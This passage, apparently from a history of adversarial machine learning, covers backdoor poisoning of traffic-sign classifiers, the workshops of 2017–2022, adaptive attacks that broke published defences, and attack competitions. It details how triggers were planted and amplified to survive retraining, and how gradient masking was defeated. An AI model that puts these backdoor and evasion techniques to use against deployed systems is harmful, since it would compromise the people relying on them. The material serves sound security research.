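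where $D$ is the original data and $S$ is the random sample. They then retrained the network on $D'$ in the usual way. Training rewards the network for getting both the clean images and the false labels right, and the pattern is an easy clue to which rule applies. In the first layer they found a filter that had specialized in recognizing it.

The network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of images with the pattern, and its error on clean images was 0.03 percentage points lower than before. The attack worked even when only 10% of the training images had the pattern. That is far more than the 1% in the Berkeley group's test on SpamBayes, but a supplier who controls the training can poison as much of the data as it wants.

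The second test used 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, meant to make the network classify stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. The network did so more than 90% of the time, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 90% to 89.3%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and tested a single photograph of it, which the network classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

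In the third test, a customer downloads the American network and retrains its final layers to recognize Swedish signs. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons that became active only when the yellow square was present. To help the backdoor survive retraining, they multiplied the weights feeding into those neurons by 10. The resulting Swedish network got 71.3% of clean signs right, compared with 72.7% for one based on a network without the backdoor, but less than 49% of signs with the square. Multiplying the weights by 30 lowered accuracy on signs with the square to 40%, but also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 65.2%, which a careful customer might notice.

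They also checked how easily someone could replace a good network with a bad one on the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular download site. The site used SHA1 hashes, short fingerprints that let a user check whether a file has changed. Twenty-two entries had no hash. Another network's hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this.

The idea had precedents. Biggio and Roli classify backdoors as a form of poisoning for integrity, a category from the Berkeley taxonomy, and Gu and colleagues cited the Berkeley group's 2011 paper for the technique. Song, Li and Liu, who helped run the workshop, and Xinyun Chen, who reviewed for it, wrote their own paper on backdoors the same year.

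### Security researchers respond in 2018

Security conferences were also adding deep learning to their programs. IEEE's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* was held alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2018. It was the only new workshop of the symposium's six that year (Ciocarlie, 2018, *SPW Report 2018*). Nikolaos Vasiloglou of Symantec chaired it, and Roberto Perdisci of the University of Georgia led the program committee. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner won the best paper award for an attack on speech recognition. But about half of the 21 accepted papers used deep learning as a security tool, for example to detect malicious web pages or fake reviews.

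Song, Goodfellow and David Evans, a security researcher at the University of Virginia, gave the keynotes. Evans (2018) said that adversarial examples had been a core problem in information security "for thousands of years", and questioned how they were usually defined.

Papernot made a more detailed comparison with older security work in his keynote at AISec that October. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) goes through the design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out for computer systems in the 1970s. One is to compare the cost of breaking a protection with the attacker's resources. Papernot said that early researchers such as Lowd and Meek had counted the attacker's costs but most recent ones had not, probably because of the surge of interest in image classifiers. A researcher can change an image instantly and in any way,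 while someone evading an intrusion detector may have to adapt every time the defender changes the detector's features.

Another principle, open design, resembles Kerckhoffs's principle. Papernot noted that secrecy does little to protect a model, because an insider can leak it and an attacker can often extract a copy. A third principle is to refuse access by default, but a classifier normally has to choose one of its known classes even for an input unlike anything in training. Papernot's example was an insurer's model whose only classes are "high risk of cancer", "high risk of diabetes" and "low risk", and which receives the records of a nearsighted patient. He suggested withholding low-confidence predictions, but conceded that an attacker could adapt to the threshold.

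He also stressed that it matters who moves first. Someone who hides a backdoor in a network has to commit to it before the defender tries to remove it, which favours the defender. A company that hides a watermark in its own network to identify stolen copies uses much the same technique, but it has to commit before the thief tries to remove the watermark.

Only three of the nine other papers in that year's AISec proceedings, published by ACM (2018), describe attacks on learning systems. Others use machine learning to find software bugs, detect fraud or identify who wrote a program.

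### From NeurIPS 2018 to ICML 2022

Papernot and Florian Tramèr, then a student at Stanford, chaired the next NeurIPS workshop, *Security in Machine Learning*, in Montreal that December. Kamalika Chaudhuri, Matt Fredrikson and Steinhardt organised it with them. According to NeurIPS (2018), the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grant-maker that also funded work on AI risk, paid for travel support and a best paper award. The social scientist danah boyd gave the keynote. Aditi Raghunathan and Marta Kwiatkowska spoke about proving that networks are safe from small changes to their inputs, Somesh Jha about adversarial examples, and Been Kim about using interpretability to decide when not to use machine learning.

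Papernot, Tramèr, Carlini, Carmela Troncoso and Shibani Santurkar organised ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* workshop, held online in April 2020. Open Philanthropy again funded a prize. The organisers now called robustness to small pixel changes a "toy" problem, and wrote that even solving it would leave real systems far from secure. They asked for work on malware detectors, voice assistants, ad blockers and systems that remember earlier queries. They also invited work on attacks that protect people from a harmful system, treating its owner as the adversary.

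Kolter spoke about going beyond provable robustness, Lujo Bauer about attacks under real-world constraints, Timnit Gebru about collecting data, and Seeta Peña Gangadharan about abstract problem-solving. Many of the 16 accepted papers were still about small changes to images, since researchers could not change what they worked on as quickly as the organisers could change the call.

ICLR's workshop *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* followed in May 2021, organised by Li, Song, Xinyun Chen, Cihang Xie, Ali Shafahi, Ding Zhao and Tom Goldstein. They wanted to bring security researchers together with AI safety researchers, and their call for papers listed "futuristic concerns about AI safety" as a topic. The invited speakers included Wagner, Kolter, Raghunathan, Alina Oprea, Aleksander Madry and Ben Zhao. *Ditto*, on fairness and robustness when many devices train models together,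 received $1,000, and *RobustBench*, a standard benchmark for robustness to adversarial examples, received $500, both funded by Open Philanthropy (ICLR, 2021).

That July, ICML's *A Blessing in Disguise* had twelve organisers, including Hang Su and Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, along with Li, Kolter, Wong and Dan Hendrycks. The organisers emphasized good uses of adversarial techniques, such as protecting privacy and improving accuracy. Speakers included Madry, Carlini, Chaudhuri and Matthias Hein. Biggio and Roli had several papers there, including one with Carlini, so the older and newer groups were by now working together. In 2022 Sijia Liu, Pin-Yu Chen, Wong, Kathrin Grosse and three others organised ICML's *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning*, where Madry spoke again.

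### The people who ran the workshops

The same names recur across five of these workshops:

| | NIPS 2017 | NeurIPS 2018 | ICLR 2020 | ICLR 2021 | ICML 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Papernot | organiser | chair | chair | | |
| Florian Tramèr | reviewer | co-chair | co-chair | | speaker |
| Nicholas Carlini | reviewer | reviewer | organiser | | speaker |
| Bo Li | organiser | | | organiser | organiser |
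| Dawn Song | organiser | | | organiser | |
| Zico Kolter | prize | | speaker | speaker | organiser |
| Eric Wong | prize | reviewer | reviewer | | organiser |

Seven of the 13 reviewers in 2017 were at Berkeley. Papernot began the abstracts of his AISec keynote and the NeurIPS 2018 workshop with almost the same sentence, about growing recognition that machine learning exposes new vulnerabilities in software. Organisers also presented their own work. Steinhardt co-wrote the paper that opened the 2018 workshop, and Goldstein co-wrote at least three papers at ICLR 2021.

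The group was open to others. Of the 41 reviewers for the ICLR 2020 workshop, 13 had also reviewed for the 2018 workshop, and the other 28 included specialists in privacy and fairness. But none of the researchers behind the Berkeley taxonomy helped to organise any of the five workshops, and neither did Biggio, Roli or Laskov, though Biggio reviewed for the 2018 workshop and chaired a session at AISec. The earlier researchers were welcome, but they did not choose the topics, which may help explain why newcomers knew so little of their work.

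### What light review let in and what it missed

Review at these workshops was quick. In the 2017 call for papers, the organisers wrote that they would judge submissions mainly by relevance, and technical papers also by novelty and scientific quality. Papers could have at most four pages of main text, and authors in the second round heard back 15 days after the deadline. A separate track accepted work already published elsewhere. At ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* workshop (2019), decisions took two weeks, and authors could submit papers under review at another venue. The workshops from 2018 to 2021 whose rules this section describes were also non-archival.

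The workshops helped people whom a main conference might have turned away. Lawyers from Harvard wrote with a Microsoft engineer about the legal side of attacks on learning systems. The security company Endgame presented a public dataset for training malware detectors. One author at ICLR 2020 was from Viewpoint School, a secondary school in California. Researchers could also challenge each other's work quickly. Two papers at NeurIPS 2018 cast doubt on logit pairing, a recent defence.

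The reviewers had little chance to check whether a defence worked. In 2018 and 2020 the organisers encouraged but did not require authors to state a threat model and release their code, where relevant. With two weeks and four pages, a reviewer could see whether the authors had tried a reasonable attack but could hardly design and run a better one. Researchers later broke many defences from this period. Kolter and Wong's prize-winning defence was less exposed to this problem because their proof covered every change within the bound. Reviewers in 2018 and 2020 could also see the authors' names, which may have helped well-known researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, co-wrote one of the 2018 papers, on detecting adversarial images.

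The IEEE workshop had stricter publication rules. In 2018 it published full papers of up to six pages in its proceedings and let authors of shorter abstracts publish a longer version elsewhere. By 2019 IEEE was including every accepted paper in the proceedings, so authors no longer had that option.

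## How the adaptive attack became the test of a defence, 2017 to 2020

Main conference papers were longer than workshop papers, typically about eight pages, but reviewers still accepted many defences that did not hold up. A few researchers therefore began testing published defences themselves. In three papers between 2017 and 2020, they used adaptive attacks to examine 32 defences and got past 30 of them, at least in part. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defined an adaptive attack as one built after the defenders have completely specified their method, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the defenders then change their method, the attacker can adapt the attack again.

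This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to classifiers. In cryptography, the principle is that the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. The Berkeley group had told designers in 2011 to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and in its earlier game the attacker moved second. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out which secrets a defender may still keep. Like a key, a classifier's secret should be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to work out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the real one.

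### Projected gradient descent

An adaptive attacker usually starts from a standard attack and alters it to suit the defence. For small changes to images, that attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD). Others had already attacked networks by repeating small gradient steps, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD was the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

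The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size $\varepsilon$. PGD takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each, since the direction that raises the error fastest changes as the picture changes:

1. Start from a random picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$.
2. Calculate the gradient of the network's error at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the error.
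4. If a pixel is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2 until the error stops rising, then try again from other random starts.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

For example, a pixel might have brightness 100, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. The attack increases the error, and its name includes "descent" only because this is the same as decreasing the error's negative.

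The extra steps make PGD a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one of their networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. It classified 56.1% of the test pictures correctly against the fast gradient sign method, but only 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but the network's error was nearly the same for all of them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture is only useful if the gradient guides the attack towards pictures the network gets wrong, and many defenders soon built networks, often by accident, whose gradients didn't.

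### Ten detectors at AISec 2017

Defences that tried to classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed by 2017, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, presented at AISec that November, Carlini and Wagner (2017) took ten detectors from seven recent papers and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

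Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first does not know that there is a detector, and the second knows everything about it, including its parameters. The third, a grey-box attacker, knows how the defenders trained the detector but has to attack a substitute. The scheme came from the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, and Biggio helped to edit the proceedings in which Carlini and Wagner's paper appeared.

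The basic attack, like Szegedy and colleagues' attack, searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the network choose a target label. To fool a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner often treated "adversarial" as one more class and ran the same search on the classifier and detector together.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. One of the six examined the network's inner layers and caught 99% of the adversarial images produced by simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

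None of the ten defences withstood an attacker with full knowledge. Kathrin Grosse, Papernot and colleagues had trained a network to assign adversarial digits to a separate class, and it detected 98.5% of them when the attacker didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool an undefended network.

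Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found a statistical pattern that separated adversarial MNIST digits from ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the borders of the images, which are almost always black but which attacks had lightened slightly. The pattern was absent from CIFAR-10, and an attacker who knew about it could avoid producing it on MNIST.

The detector that held up best, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, switched off random parts of the network and flagged a picture if the predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the pictures from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then searched for pictures that fooled many of the randomly reduced networks at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than before, but people still could not see them. A defender who had tried only the first attack could have honestly reported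 that an adaptive attack mostly failed.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied three defences, each built from several weaker parts, and concluded that such ensembles are not strong.

### Obfuscated gradients at ICLR 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner next examined defences newly accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They took all those that claimed to resist a white-box attacker, except two that came with proofs, which left nine. Seven of these relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Such a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker, but the adversarial examples still exist and can be found by other means. Athalye and colleagues identified three ways in which this happens, and an attack technique to overcome each.

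**Shattered gradients** come from operations that have no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, which Goodfellow and others had proposed, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Making the pixel slightly brighter usually leaves the code the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To get around this, the attacker runs the picture forwards through the real defence, but uses a smooth function that resembles it when working backwards to calculate the gradient. Many defences only clean up the picture, so that the cleaned version $g(x)$ is close to $x$. The attacker can then pretend on the way back that the cleaning step did nothing:

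$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors do little harm over many steps. Athalye and colleagues called this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. On CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels, it cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding from 50% to zero. A version of the defence that also used adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

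**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that behave randomly. Cihang Xie and colleagues resized each picture to a random size and put a random border around it before classifying it. A gradient for one size and border is a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws $t_1, \dots, t_n$ of the transformation, a technique called Expectation over Transformation:

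$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 32.8% to zero by averaging over random choices, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

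**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from defences that rebuild the picture in a long loop before classifying it. Computing the gradient multiplies slopes together back through the loop, so the result shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker avoids this by writing $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only pictures that the loop would leave unchanged, and searching over $z$ without going through the loop.

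Defense-GAN replaces each picture with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found pictures from the generator that fooled the classifier, which would defeat the defence if it always found the nearest picture. But the real search loop is inexact, and these pictures no longer fooled the classifier after passing through it. A second attack, which used a smooth substitute for the loop, succeeded on 45% of digits. Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that they broke just partially. They also used a smooth substitute against PixelDefend, a similar defence, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

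Sometimes the defenders' own results had included signs that their attacks were too weak. Adversarial images made for a different network reduced the accuracy of the stronger version of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the defenders' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack should have reduced accuracy at least as much. The two ICLR defences that were as robust as claimed were both forms of adversarial training.

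### Accuracy against the best attack for each picture

Defenders who try several attacks also have to combine the results properly. Suppose that they test ten pictures, and that two attacks each break a different four:

| | Pictures 1–4 | Pictures 5–8 | Pictures 9–10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | right | right | 60% |
| Attack B | right | wrong | right | 60% |
| Best attack for each picture | wrong | wrong | right | 20% |

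It would be misleading to report 60%. A white-box attacker can run both attacks on a private copy of the model and use whichever works, so only two of the ten pictures are safe. Let $r(a(x))$ be 1 if the model is right about picture $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 if it is wrong. The correct figure is

$$\underset{x}{\text{mean}} \; \min_{a} \; r(a(x)), \quad \text{not} \quad \min_{a} \; \underset{x}{\text{mean}} \; r(a(x)).$$

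The first expression takes the worst result for each picture and then averages those results. The second averages each attack's results over all the pictures and then takes the worst average, which here is 60%. Even the 20% is only an upper limit, since a third attack might break the last two pictures.

Carlini and colleagues noted that the two figures are often close in practice. But the rule also stops authors from claiming that one defence is better against attack A and another against attack B, a claim that is of little use to a user if one of the attacks is weak.

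### The 2019 checklist

In February 2019, nine researchers from Google, MIT and the University of Tübingen turned these lessons into a checklist. They included Carlini, Athalye, Papernot, Goodfellow and Mądry, and they invited others to help revise it. They wrote it for reviewers as well as for authors. A reviewer with a new defence paper could use the main items like this:

| What to look for | Sign of trouble |
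|---|---|
| A threat model with the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities | The attacker does not know about the defence |
| Attacks on the whole defence, with an objective that suits it | The authors ran only standard attacks with default settings |
| Accuracy on ordinary inputs, and false alarms for a detector | The defence makes the model much less useful when nobody attacks |
| Accuracy at larger and larger budgets | Accuracy never falls to the level of guessing |
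| Both one-step and repeated attacks | The one-step attack does better |
| White-box and black-box attacks, compared picture by picture | The black-box attack works where the white-box attack fails |
| Enough steps for the attack to finish | Doubling the number of steps breaks more pictures |
| For a random defence, a test with the randomness fixed | The attack still fails, so it probably has a fault |
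| Code and the trained model | Nobody else can repeat the test |

Several of these checks need no special insight into the defence. For example, an attacker who can change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. No classifier can do better than guessing on grey squares, so measured accuracy above chance with changes that large means the attack is broken.

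Other items call for judgement, and Carlini and colleagues used the first item to warn readers not to follow the list mindlessly. They described the list as "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every check, and Mądry and colleagues' defence, one of the strongest known, did not satisfy them all.

The list also corrected a misreading of the AISec paper. Carlini and Wagner had included the unaware attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker. They regretted not making this explicit and asked people to stop citing the paper to justify testing against such an attacker.

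Attackers had rules to follow too. If defenders claim that a model resists changes of up to 1.5 in $\ell_2$ distance, an attacker has to fool it within that limit. Fooling the model with another kind of change does not refute the claim, though it may be useful research.

### Thirteen more defences in 2020

Authors took up the advice quickly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then asked whether the newer defences were any better.

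They chose thirteen from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They wanted a variety of ideas, so they included only one defence when they expected two to fail in the same way, and they reported every one they had chosen. This was not a random sample, and it cannot give a failure rate for all defences. But each of the thirteen had passed review at a leading conference, and all of them did worse against the new attacks than their authors had reported. These are six of the results on CIFAR-10:

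| Defence | Accuracy in the defenders' tests | Accuracy after a better attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, integrated version | 30% | 11% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 44% |

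Without the Mixup defence, the network in the last row already had an accuracy of 42.5%, so the defence had added almost nothing.

The attacks used only known techniques. Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong answers, and its designers had tested it with just ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut its accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts on each picture. A different type of attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, cut it to 5%, and repeating that attack on the remaining pictures cut it to zero.

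k-Winners Take All was designed to ruin the gradient. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so a tiny change in the picture can make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture, which smoothed out the jumps. The defence also undid most of the benefit of adversarial training, because the attack used during training had been too weak to find the worst examples.

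The designers' evaluation of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training looked sound at first but contained a subtler mistake. The integrated version of the defence has a separate detector for each class, and rejects a picture unless the detector for the predicted class accepts it. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although an attacker needs to fool only one. This wasted much of the small change the attack was allowed to make to the picture. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and attacked the classifier and then that class's detector. Their general rule is that raising an attack's objective should always bring the attack closer to success.

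The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues were usually simpler than the defenders' own. One defence rejected pictures that were either too sensitive to random noise or too far from the boundary between classes. Its designers had tested it with an attack that combined four objectives, which are hard to satisfy at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial picture that the network classified with high confidence, then blended it with the original until it passed both checks. The defence detected none of these pictures, and its accuracy fell to zero.

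### Adversarial training and certified defences

Adversarial training came through these tests better than anything else without a proof. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+d, y) \Big].$$

For each training picture, PGD looks for the change $d$ that causes the largest error. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered picture. The attack in the inner step must be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the fast gradient sign method and a large budget, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of examples it produces but had no resistance to PGD.

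On digits, with a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, the PGD-trained network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, it kept 45.8%. They published the code and challenged others to find a stronger attack, and the next year Athalye and colleagues still measured 47% on CIFAR-10. The method has stayed in use, and *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes PGD as the most widely used method for the inner step.

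Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.2% to 87.3% and required much larger networks. Athalye and colleagues added that it was hard to apply to a dataset the size of ImageNet, and that training on one kind of change to the pictures gives only limited protection against others.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the prediction, so the guarantee covers every possible attack within that distance. Most early methods worked only on small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that works with networks of any size. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies all of them, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture only slightly changes the distribution of noisy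 copies, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top class wins at least a share $p_A$ of the votes, and no other class wins more than $p_B$, then the answer cannot change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guaranteed distance is about 0.64. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger distance is possible without knowing more about the network. On ImageNet, their classifier was provably right on 49% of pictures for any change smaller than 0.5. The figure fell to 37% at a distance of 1 and 12% at a distance of 3.

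These distances are small. A change of size 1 could move 1,000 of a photograph's roughly 150,000 values by 8 brightness levels each. Moving all of them by 8 levels, as the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget allows, would be a change of about 12. The shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ are estimates from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where available, but noted that the best defences without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness.

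### Objections to the norm

There is no set procedure for deciding whether an attack is adaptive enough. Defenders often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without checking whether it suited their own, and reviewers at leading conferences accepted the results. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no fixed procedure could work, because for any attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Their hand-designed attacks completely broke two defences that AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks, broke only partly. They published how they had arrived at each attack, including their failed attempts, so that others could learn the method. Their argument against automating the test is good, but it leaves reviewers with a hard decision. An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the authors gave up too soon, and reviewers may be unable to tell which from the paper.

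The norm also puts a heavy burden on defenders. They have to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does, and they have to try their hardest to break a defence they have spent months building. In response, Carlini and colleagues quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". Defenders have some protection because they choose the threat model, and attackers have to respect it.

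Designers of defences can also take on some of the work of evaluation by releasing their code. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as they did evaluating them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner could get code for only three of the ten detectors they evaluated. By 2020, the designers of all thirteen defences either published their code or provided it on request.

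Attack papers can also seem easier to publish, since one working attack is enough for a result while a defence can fail at any time. If so, researchers have a reason to avoid the harder problem of defence. Carlini and colleagues agreed that research on attacks had flourished while defences made slow progress. But much of that research applied attacks to new systems, and testing other people's defences was much rarer. They estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one set out to re-examine earlier ones, which suggests that too few people were checking defences. The estimate covered papers posted online, so it does not show which kind had the better chance of acceptance.

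### The standing of people who break defences

Carlini and Wagner published their test of ten detectors at AISec, a workshop held alongside a security conference. Less than a year later, their paper with Athalye appeared at ICML, one of the leading machine learning conferences. By 2019, people who broke defences were helping to write the advice for reviewers. Breaking a published defence had become a recognized contribution to machine learning, even when the only result was that the defence did not work. This favoured security researchers, who were used to thinking about how an opponent would respond. Carlini and Wagner had pointed out at AISec that a higher benchmark score is a useful result in most of machine learning, but not in security.

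Attackers and defenders stayed on fairly friendly terms, partly because they were often the same people. Papernot and Goodfellow had each helped to design a defence that Carlini and Wagner broke, and both then worked on the checklist. Bo Li, Dawn Song and Cihang Xie had also worked on defences broken in 2018, and later organised the 2021 ICLR security workshop. Tramèr and colleagues followed the security custom of responsible disclosure and contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve groups replied, and all confirmed the results.

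Few people did this work. Carlini co-wrote all four of the main papers, and Athalye, Wagner and Mądry each co-wrote two. Reviewers now expected every defence to be tested against adaptive attacks, but few of them had practised designing such attacks themselves.

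## Contests on image classifiers and malware detectors, 2017 to 2022

Few reviewers could design an adaptive attack, but a contest could recruit rival teams to attack each other's defences. Google Brain organised one for NIPS 2017. In their report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a contest is weaker evidence than a proof, but thought it much closer to real security than a test by the defence's own designers, because both sides want to win.

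### The NIPS 2017 competition

Teams submitted programs in three tracks: non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. A non-targeted attack had to produce images that a classifier would give any wrong label, and a targeted attack had to produce images that it would give a particular wrong label chosen by the organisers. The defences were classifiers. The organisers ran every attack against every defence, and attackers could neither see the defences nor send them queries.

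The organisers used 5,000 secret photographs in batches of 100. For each batch they limited the change to any pixel to 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels out of 255, chosen at random, and reduced larger changes to that limit. Each program had 500 seconds per batch. Three optional practice rounds took place in August and September 2017, and only the final round, with a deadline of 1 October, counted. It drew 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

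TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its attack repeats small gradient steps, as projected gradient descent does, but keeps a running total $g$ of the gradients so far:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu g^t + \frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(g^{t+1}).$$

An ordinary repeated attack tends to exploit quirks of the model it was built on, so its pictures often fail against other models. The running total gives more weight to directions that keep raising the error. In the non-targeted track, the team took ten steps with $\mu = 1$ against the combined output of eight classifiers, since a picture that fools all eight is more likely to fool another. The attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the fast gradient sign method. Targeted attacks were much harder to transfer to unknown classifiers, and the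 team's winning score in the targeted track was 40.2%. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the method.

TSAIL's defence was a denoiser, a network that estimates the noise an attacker has added to a picture and subtracts it before classification. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, explain that they first trained it to restore the original pixels. This removed much of the noise, but the classifier's later layers amplified what was left until the label was wrong again. They therefore trained the denoiser to minimize

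$$\|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1,$$

where $x$ is the clean picture, $\hat{x}$ is the denoised one, and $f_l$ is the output of a late layer of the classifier. The denoised picture only has to look right to the classifier.

Cihang Xie and colleagues came second with their random resizing defence. Yerkebulan Berdibekov came fourth with a defence that smoothed each picture using a filter two pixels wide, then passed it to several adversarially trained networks.

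### Average scores and worst cases

A defence's score was its accuracy averaged over all $N$ pictures and all attacks in the set $A$ of submitted attacks that ran without failing:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big].$$

The bracket is 1 when the defence gives picture $I_k$ its correct label $y_k$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Attacks earned a point each time they fooled a defence. Suppose that there are only two of each, and that the table shows how often each defence is right:

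| | Attack A | Attack B | Defence's score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 95% | 35% | 65% | 35% |
| Defence 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Attack's score | 22.5% | 52.5% | | |

Defence 1 wins, although an attacker would use attack B and fool it 65% of the time. If eight more teams submitted attacks like A, its average score would rise to 89% without any change to the defence. Weak entries can therefore make a vulnerable defence look strong.

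The organisers saw the problem and calculated worst cases after the contest:

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Berdibekov | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Moraes would have won on this measure. Even 53.6% is only an upper limit on robustness, because it is not based on the most effective attack on each picture. More importantly, none of the attackers had seen the defence. In the example, someone who studied Defence 2 might build an attack C that reduced its accuracy to zero, and neither column of the table would show this weakness.

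### Breaking the winning denoiser

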